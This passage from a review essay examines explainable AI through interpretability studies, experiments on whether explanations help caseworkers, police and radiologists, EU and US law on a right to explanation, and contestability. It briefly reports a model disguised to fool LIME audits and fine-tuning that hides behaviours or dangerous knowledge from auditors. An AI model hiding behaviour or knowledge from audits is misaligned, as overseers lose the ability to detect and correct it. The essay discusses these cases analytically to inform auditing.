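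Larger models may be harder to read in this respect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that bigger ones need more neurons for each word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the Goodfire results hold for those companies' unpublished models, though some of the results probably do.

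Understanding the parts also doesn't guarantee understanding how they work together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied connections that look important but are irrelevant or even harmful to what the model does. Someone who treated such a connection as part of the model's reasoning would explain the model incorrectly. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, still described neurons as mixing several concepts, so the question isn't settled even within one company.

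To explain Sara's case at this level, an investigator would have to trace how a language model turned one line of a bank statement into a judgement about wages, then show that changing the neurons involved changed the result. None of these studies did that for a decision about a real person, but they are closer to helping auditors. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden. It also found that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor needs the model's internal numbers for this work, and companies that sell access to a model rarely share them.

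### What an imperfect explanation can reveal

Defenders of explanation reply that an explanation can reveal a mistake without being fully faithful. The students who saw that a model recognised wolves by the snow didn't need a full account of its calculations to distrust it. Even Bordt and colleagues, who reject post-hoc explanations in disputes, accept that they help with debugging and scientific discovery. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals for developers to use alongside other checks.

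The experiment by Slack and colleagues partly supports this defence. Before they disguised their racist model, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for one defendant and every other input a weight of zero. Afterwards, it gave race no weight and a meaningless extra input a weight of 0.42. LIME therefore exposed the model's bias when nobody had tried to hide it. Many harmful models probably result from carelessness rather than deliberate deception, and explanations can help find them.

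An explanation is much better evidence of a fault than of its absence. If a lender's own explanation ranks race as the most important input, an inspector has good reason to investigate, because the lender had a strong incentive to produce a different one. If race doesn't appear, the model may not use it, the method may have missed it, or the lender may have hidden it. An explanation can also wrongly suggest a fault, since some versions of SHAP can attribute a large share of a decision to an input that the model ignores. The inspector should therefore check by changing the input and running the model again. A developer can do this in minutes, but a refused applicant usually can't and needs the lender, a court or an inspector to do it for her.

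## Do explanations help decision-makers decide better?

A caseworker may receive an explanation that describes the model correctly and still make the wrong decision. Supporters of explanations expect them to help caseworkers accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have to compare people who get advice with an explanation to people who get the same advice without one. If the second group got no advice, the difference between the groups would also include the benefit of the advice itself.

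Even with the right comparison, a rise in accuracy can mislead. Let $p$ be the share of advice that is right, $a$ the share of right advice that people accept, and $r$ the share of wrong advice that they replace with the right answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 benefit claims, and caseworkers accept 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They accept 56 right answers and catch 6 of the 20 mistakes, so they get 62 claims right. Now suppose explanations make the advice more persuasive, and caseworkers accept 90% of it, right or wrong. They get 74 claims right (72 + 2) but catch only two mistakes. They would get 80 right if they accepted all the advice without reading it. An office that employs caseworkers to catch the model's mistakes needs explanations that help them reject more wrong advice, or at least accept more right advice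 without accepting more wrong advice.

### Experiments on government decisions

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, asked people to decide 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands. In one condition, participants had no algorithm. In another, they had suggestions from business rules, written by people to put the law into a form a computer can apply, and could look up the rules and data behind each suggestion. In the third, the suggestions came from a machine-learning model, and participants could see only how certain each one was. In both conditions with an algorithm, half of the suggestions were wrong, and participants did not know this in advance.

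The researchers could not recruit enough officials from the Dutch immigration service, so most participants were master's students on courses that prepare people for government work. "Experienced" participants were people who had applied for a Dutch residence permit themselves. Each condition had 30 experienced and 30 inexperienced participants.

| Average number of right decisions, out of 30 | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
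|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

People did better with either algorithm than without one, although anyone who copied every suggestion would have got only 15 right. Janssen and colleagues conclude that explainable systems, when combined with experience, help people detect wrong suggestions. But even experienced people using business rules made almost three mistakes on average. Experience seems to have mattered more than the explanations, since experienced people with no algorithm did better than inexperienced people with business rules.

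The experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed, because it changed both the type of algorithm and its explainability at once. The business rules missed exceptions that nobody had written into them, while the machine-learning model had learned from faulty data and overlooked subtle differences between cases. Participants may have found the business rules' mistakes easier to spot. Seeing the rules may also have reminded them of the law, which would have helped even without a suggestion from the algorithm. A cleaner test would give everyone the same suggestions from business rules and hide the rules from half the participants.

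In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) varied the advice and its explanation separately. They showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects, either the one police would normally choose, based on interviews with other officers, or the alternative. The recommendation came with or without an explanation, and the officers rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

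| Average trust | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations significantly more when they matched the officers' professional judgement, and they were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted. Explanations had no significant effect. Baum and colleagues argued that decision-makers need an explanation most when the system disagrees with them. The small rise in the bottom row fits this, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

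The explanations were very short. In the robbery, for example, officers read that suspects often flee by the motorway, which they already knew. A more informative explanation might have had more effect. The researchers also did not score the choices as right or wrong, so the experiment shows what officers trusted, not whether they decided well. It still suggests that human oversight is limited, because officers may overrule a system whose mistakes conflict with their experience but are unlikely to notice a mistake they would have made themselves.

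### The results of many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles whose experiments measured how often people chose correctly between two options. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

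| Comparison | Participants | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores typically vary by 15 percentage points, people given advice with an explanation would score about eight points higher than people given no advice, but only a little over one point higher than people given advice without an explanation.

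The results differ so much because the top row includes the benefit of the advice. A person can improve by copying a good model without understanding it at all. Most of the gain clearly comes from the advice, but subtracting one row from the other would not give the exact amount, because the rows come from partly different experiments.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing within one group of people. In its experiment, 27 participants were given puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose significantly after the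 explanation, even though the explanation had not made their answers more accurate.

Even the small benefit of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in the experiments at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall figure falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true average could be zero.

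The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions, which include LIME and SHAP, had an average benefit of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but differences this small could be due to chance. Some of the comparison group's "unexplained" advice came with a confidence score, which may have helped that group and made explanations look less useful. Haag left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after deciding, so the results do not cover what people might learn from explanations over time.

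### Why explanations add so little

Automation bias is part of the reason. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, almost a third of them in healthcare. In one of these experiments, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

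An explanation could counter this by revealing the mistake, but people often use it as a shortcut. Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment in which Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps showing where the AI had detected something suspicious. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Overall, however, the groups did not differ significantly. Wrong answers can have plausible explanations, and people may take the fact that a system gives an explanation as a sign that it is competent. Longer explanations also tend to seem more convincing.

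Checking an explanation takes effort too. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check the explanation and ten minutes to decide the claim without it, he has little reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance, but only under certain conditions. Romeo and Conti report that Vasconcelos and colleagues argue people value an easy explanation more when the task is hard. For Sara's caseworker, one line about the €2,400 deposit would have been more useful than a chart of every deposit, because he could have checked it by phone.

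People also favour advice that confirms what they already believe. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that Romeo and Conti review, participants used an algorithm's scores to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch-sounding one. A human check of this kind would make the outcome more discriminatory than the scores were.

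This seems to conflict with automation bias, since some people follow the machine against their own judgement and others follow it only when it agrees with them. How strongly they hold their own opinion may explain much of the difference. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds that a participant would switch to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Police officers have firm ideas about how robbers escape, while a radiologist looking at a faint shadow may have no firm opinion.

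Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how explanations might increase reliance on wrong advice. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, received advice from an AI and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers less accurate overall.

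Participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. Those who trusted it more, or held it more responsible, switched to wrong answers more often. With both attitudes held constant, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. In the statistical model, this helpful effect was −0.255 and the harmful effect through trust and responsibility was 0.428, leaving a net harmful effect of 0.173.

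These figures are weaker evidence than they look because Matschak and colleagues measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, even though they assigned the explanations at random. Someone who had just followed the AI's advice might have justified that choice by rating the AI as competent. The correlation between the explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200. The experiment supports Lima and colleagues' suggestion that explanations can shift responsibility onto a system, but the direct correlation was also weak, at 0.10.

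### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments presented explanations as charts, highlighted pictures or lists of inputs. Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which should be easier to understand but may also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations helped 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All participants saw predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and no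 style made a significant difference to participants' accuracy. The more persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

Cohen and colleagues got a much better result with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. They divided 80 people into four groups, each with a different kind of help from ChatGPT-5, and made sure that 60% of the AI's answers were right.

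| Help | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, as supporters of explanation hope, and only the group given them did better than the AI alone. People still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Each group had only 20 members, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes. One of these is probably a copying error, so the result for corrected mistakes needs checking.

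The same researchers found no such benefit in a separate experiment with 100 people and the pattern puzzles. People who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, against 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The results probably differ because a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas a confident description of shapes is harder to check without solving the puzzle. An explanation of a benefits decision can include claims of both kinds. A caseworker can check whether the model applied the income limit correctly but may be unable to tell from the file whether a deposit was a loan.

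Another experiment suggests that language models can learn to write more useful explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI. Without explanations, they were right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. Five ordinary kinds of explanation raised accuracy on human-written texts from 55.0% to around 60–63%, but accuracy on AI-written texts was still no more than 50%. The researchers then trained a model on records of how people had responded to earlier explanations. With the explanations this model wrote, accuracy on human-written texts reached 66.7%.

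The same work gives a reason not to test explanations on simulated users. When a language model replaced the human participants, it was right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, while people did little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the language model could already recognise AI-written text. A company that tested its explanations this way could conclude that they worked even if they helped its staff very little.

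A language model could also explain why it is uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared such explanations with the usual kind, which justify the model's verdict, in a fact-checking task. Participants found the written explanations helpful, particularly when the advice was right or the model was highly confident. But a model can be confident and wrong, and participants in several other experiments liked explanations that did not improve their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that commercial search services now attach explanations and links to their AI-written answers, so many people also have to judge such explanations outside experiments.

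### Making people check

Some methods require people to think before they accept advice. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with the help of an AI. Some had to choose first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who received ordinary explanations, and did about as well when the advice was right. They also liked and trusted their system less, because it took more effort. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, so these methods may do little for a tired caseworker trying to finish a file.

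The timing of the AI's advice also matters. According to Romeo and Conti, Agudo and colleagues found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own opinion. But Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors made more accurate diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's advice first, because doctors who decided first sometimes kept their own answer when the AI was right. An office that is mainly worried about the model's mistakes should therefore ask staff for an independent judgement first, though this may reduce accuracy if the model is much better than they are.

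Warnings can also encourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to choose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Participants told about possible errors checked more thoroughly, and those who checked more made better decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the result had no significant effect on how much they checked. This finding fits poorly with Baum and colleagues' expectation that the prospect of blame makes people take care, although a reminder in an experiment is much milder than a real risk of losing a job. The finding also gives reason to doubt one safeguard that Matschak and colleagues propose, a message telling users that the final decision remains theirs. Their other proposals, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, have better support.

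Some measures that reduce over-reliance on a model also slow decisions, according to a comparison by Bo and colleagues that Marusich and colleagues cite. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims with a model that gets 50 wrong, and a prompt to check adds three minutes to each claim. If caseworkers catch 20 more mistakes, the office spends 50 extra hours, or two and a half hours per extra mistake caught. That time seems worth spending to protect a family's housing benefit, but not to correct a film recommendation. The office could save time by showing the prompt only when the model recommends refusing or stopping a benefit, though it would then miss some mistakes in the claimant's favour.

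Another way to save time is to let the AI decide when it is confident. Cohen and colleagues used the answers from their second puzzle experiment to calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided whenever its top choice was much more probable than its next choice, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided everything. The researchers did not test this arrangement with participants. It would leave nobody to check the cases where the AI was confident but wrong, and those may include the people whose circumstances are most unusual.

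### When people disagree about the right decision

Most of these experiments could count mistakes because the researchers knew the right answers. Janssen and colleagues deliberately used only immigration cases whose outcomes nobody had contested. Many government decisions have no agreed right answer. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) argues that explanations will often fail to win acceptance when people dispute both the facts of a problem and the values that should settle it.

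The British government, for example, used a system to decide which visa applications needed closer scrutiny. Officials still made the final decisions, but critics feared that the system would create "speedy boarding for white people". Even if an official correctly explained why one applicant had received extra checks, and that applicant accepted the reasons, others could still object to the pattern across all applicants. An explanation also has to simplify the model, and opponents can dispute how it does so. If the model later learns from new data, an earlier explanation may no longer apply, which gives opponents another reason for distrust.

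De Bruijn and colleagues expect people's response to an explanation to depend on how political the subject is and how much the decision affects them. Hardly anyone wants an explanation of a minor decision on an uncontroversial subject. When a decision has serious effects and the subject is highly political, people will look for reasons to distrust the explanation, however good it is. Even on an uncontroversial subject, a person who loses a permit or a subsidy has a motive to turn the decision into a political issue.

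This account of why explanations may not produce trust is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers chose three cases because they illustrated failures, and they say all three systems were opaque, so the public never had a good explanation to reject. Their statement that "it is impossible to explain something ambiguous" is also too strong. If the benefit rules do not define income, an explanation can still reveal that the model counts a loan from a relative as income. The explanation can't settle whether the model should do so, but without it the caseworker might not realise there was a choice to make.

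For contested decisions, de Bruijn and colleagues recommend relying less on explanations of the algorithm. A judge who uses a risk score should have to justify the verdict itself, because the obligation to give reasons may prompt the judge to examine the score critically. Organisations could also run several algorithms trained on independently collected data and have a person decide when the results differ, although algorithms can agree because they share the same mistake. Professionals could also judge some cases without the algorithm and then compare their answers with the algorithm's. These measures would at least make disagreements visible, but they would take more time and money than an explanation.

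### Whether human reasoning is any clearer

Judges and caseworkers are hard to understand too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They review evidence of serious transparency problems in human decision-making and argue that AI is little worse in some respects and better in others. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as follows:

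1. People who make decisions are no more transparent than opaque AI systems that make them.
2. If people are no more transparent, critics are wrong to want more transparency from opaque AI.
3. So the critics are wrong to want it.

Psychological research gives the argument some support. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. The police experiment is consistent with this. An officer might sincerely say that he followed a recommendation because it was sound, when he followed it mainly because it matched his first thought. Giving a person the final decision may then add a second opaque process to the algorithm's.

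Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. The second premise looks weak, because officials and algorithms could both be too opaque. There are also practical reasons to ask more of a model. A caseworker who misunderstands loans affects the claims he handles, while a model with the same fault affects every claim in the city. An investigator can also change one fact in a file and run the model again, but can't make a caseworker forget the file and decide again.

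Zerilli and colleagues' argument is more convincing against a ban on advice that nobody can explain. Haag's results suggest that such a ban could make decisions less accurate, because people gain much more from the advice than from the explanation. A hospital that can confirm diagnoses with later tests might reasonably use an accurate model it can't explain, if it also measures how often its doctors make mistakes by following the model. A welfare office has a weaker case, because it may never learn that it wrongly stopped someone's benefit unless that person appeals.

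## Do explanations help the people affected?

Whether Sara appeals against losing her housing benefit depends partly on what the city tells her. She may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and each goal requires different information.

The model counted her brother's €2,400 loan as wages, which put her €300 a month over the income limit. To understand the decision, she needs to know that the city estimates income from bank deposits and compares the estimate with the limit. To contest it, she needs to know which deposit put her over, what the benefit rules count as income, and where and by when to appeal. To get her benefit back later, she needs to know what would change the result.

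An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. The city could truthfully tell Sara that she would have kept her benefit if she had deposited €900 less. But this wouldn't show her that the city was wrong to count any of the loan. It isn't much use as advice either, because if the model uses only the last three months of data, the loan will soon drop out of the calculation and she will qualify again without doing anything.

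The law professor Margot Kaminski has argued that people's rights should determine what information they get. For example, someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, relies on this argument. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) points out that people affected by decisions also tend to know little about the technology or the field in which it is used. The information therefore has to be simple as well as relevant.

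### The dispute over European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

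Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the GDPR explicitly mentions explanation only in recital 71, which is part of the introductory text and not binding in itself. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. In their view, it gave people only a limited right to be informed about how a system worked in general, which an organisation could satisfy before making any decision.

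Wachter and colleagues thought people should get explanations. They proposed counterfactuals as a practical remedy that organisations could offer without revealing their models, whether or not the law required it.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, also writing in 2017, doubted that a right to an explanation would help much even if it existed. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law appears to protect people by giving them information that most of them lack the time, money or expertise to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this gap would remain under any statute, because even an accurate account of which inputs mattered is not meaningful to someone who can't use it to contest, correct or object.

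### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked how the company had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold the rest. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

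An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The company gave her nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had complied. CK sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The court asked the EU's highest court how much of this the GDPR required.

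In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". It first considered the wording of the GDPR, whose term for "meaningful" suggests useful or relevant information in some languages and important information in others. The court treated these senses as complementary. It also noted that the GDPR requires organisations to communicate concisely and intelligibly. Finally, it reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

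The company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data. A general description written in advance would not be enough. The ruling settles the central legal question against the reading Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had defended. The judges also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because most people couldn't follow either. They suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual remedy Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

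The judgment also made it harder for companies to use trade secrecy as an excuse for withholding information. A company that wants to do so must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule normally denying people access when that would reveal a trade secret. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the GDPR is an important guide to the EU's newer rules on consumer credit, which use similar wording.

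CK still has no simple way to check what the company tells her. The Court of Justice held that she could ask why her real profile differed from the one the company had described to her, but it did not say that she must receive the formula or other people's scores. The company could still give her a wrong or self-serving explanation, although a court could easily test a counterfactual by rerunning the model.

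The right also covers only decisions that count as solely automated. The Court had interpreted this broadly in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Sara's lawyer could make a similar argument because her caseworker accepted the model's figure, but the city would reply that the caseworker had been free to reject it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt a right to explanation would be effective, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules.

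### The AI Act's right to an explanation

According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the AI system, if it based a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played and the "main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in employment, education and access to essential services, except for those used in critical infrastructure.

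The caseworker's involvement would therefore not prevent Sara from claiming an explanation under Article 86. But the article does not explicitly require the deployer to reveal how the model weighed her data, and it gives her no right to have the decision changed. EU or national law can create exceptions. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

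It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, which a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) also gave for the right to explanation. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so formally the article has applied since August 2026.

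The same regulation contains a grace period that may matter more. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless. Every system in use in December 2026 will have been on the market before the rules take effect so, read literally, the Act does not let someone who is refused a job with the help of such a system today rely on Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, so Sara might have to wait more than three years. A court could take a more generous view, because the grace period is meant to spare companies from altering existing products, and a city can write Sara a letter without altering its system.

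Even a deployer willing to explain its decisions may lack the information to do so. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply explanation cards with their systems to help meet Article 13, which requires developers to make the systems transparent to deployers. The cards could also help deployers answer the people affected. But Article 13 is among the postponed rules.

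### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low or that she did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. If the lender relied on a credit report, a separate law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

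These notices help people find errors in their files but are much less useful for planning what to change before applying again. The lender in the earlier example could truthfully list a recent default, no steady income and a short credit history as its reasons, and the applicant still would not know that she could not be approved without a steady income.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit notices |
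|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Significant ones based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit, however the lender made them |
| What the person learns | The procedure and principles applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
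| Main gap | Decisions in which a person plays a real part | Probably most existing systems, for now | How much each reason counted, and what would be enough |

None of these explanations has to include results for other people, so they are poor evidence of discrimination.

### Trust and the ability to contest

Explanations can help citizens trust government decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested this with two invented cases: a visa refusal, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. The experiments compared the effects of making an algorithm accessible to outsiders and of explaining it.

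Explaining the algorithm did more to make it seem trustworthy than giving access to its code. To some extent, transparency also increased trust in the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the visa and welfare cases, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Still, the experiments suggest that an office that publishes its code without explaining it should not expect much more trust from citizens.

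Trusting the decision helps Sara only if it is right. A letter saying the city had carefully assessed her bank records and found her income too high might well persuade her to give up. A letter that mentioned the €2,400 deposit might make her trust the city less, but it would show her what to challenge. An office that judged its letters by how much people trusted them could easily choose the first letter.

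A better experiment would measure whether people could contest decisions. Researchers could put mistakes into half the decisions, give some participants an explanation, and count how many noticed a mistake and objected on the right grounds. They would also need to count objections to correct decisions, since an explanation that made everyone appeal would be little help.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025), in *Information that matters*, asked people what they wanted to know instead of choosing the information for them. The interviews, with people who had little technical knowledge, covered an algorithm that predicts employment prospects and a wristband that monitors the health of elderly people in care. Participants had to decide whether each system should be adopted and could ask any questions they liked, which the researchers answered aloud.

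The answers made participants more confident in their decisions, but their understanding did not always improve as much. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how much they had understood, and some tried to rely on somebody else to understand it for them. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they can explain how something works. Someone who overestimates their understanding of a benefits decision may stop asking questions too early.

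Participants who thought a system was risky wanted to know why anyone meant to use it, while those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can't show why a system was adopted, because those reasons are not in the model, but design records of the kind Kroll wants could. However, these participants were judging a proposal rather than a decision about themselves. Someone whose rent money has just stopped may care more about the next payment than about why the city uses the system.

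Changing the format of explanations has not reliably improved people's understanding. In research that Schmude and colleagues review, Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations helped people understand a model for student admissions. Bove and colleagues tried to repeat the result with car insurance but found the opposite effect. In another study, people preferred pictures to text but had difficulty interpreting the pictures correctly. SHAP explanations of an automated financial adviser's recommendations neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the adviser to the right degree.

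These results support Edwards and Veale's worry about expertise, but they do not show that explanations are useless for contesting a decision. In most of the studies, people had to understand a system, which is harder than spotting a false statement about one's own life. Sara can recognise her brother's loan on a list of deposits without understanding the model.

### Dependence on officials and experts

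In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that even correct explanations can leave people more dependent on the state and on technical experts. A counterfactual explanation shows someone how to get the outcome she wants, but it also gives the people who run the system influence over how she lives.

Pamuk's main example is an imagined child protection agency that uses an algorithm to assess risk and tells parents what would lower their score. It might tell them to keep appointments, give up alcohol, get mental health treatment or move to a new home. There could be many ways to lower the score, but parents would see only those the system selected. They could not judge whether the advice made sense, and with their child at stake they could hardly ignore it. Pamuk adds that people who follow such advice make the algorithm more accurate by behaving as it predicts, which makes it harder to reform.

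Fuller disclosure creates a different kind of dependence, because most people can't interpret a technical account of a model and need experts to select and translate the important parts. Officials often need experts too, and may hire the company that built the system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the authorities were unusually open about a tool that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. They shared much of their data and method and commissioned outside evaluations. Even so, the public was left with experts who disagreed about racial bias. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced this bias, and a commissioned study found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities by distrusting the predictions.

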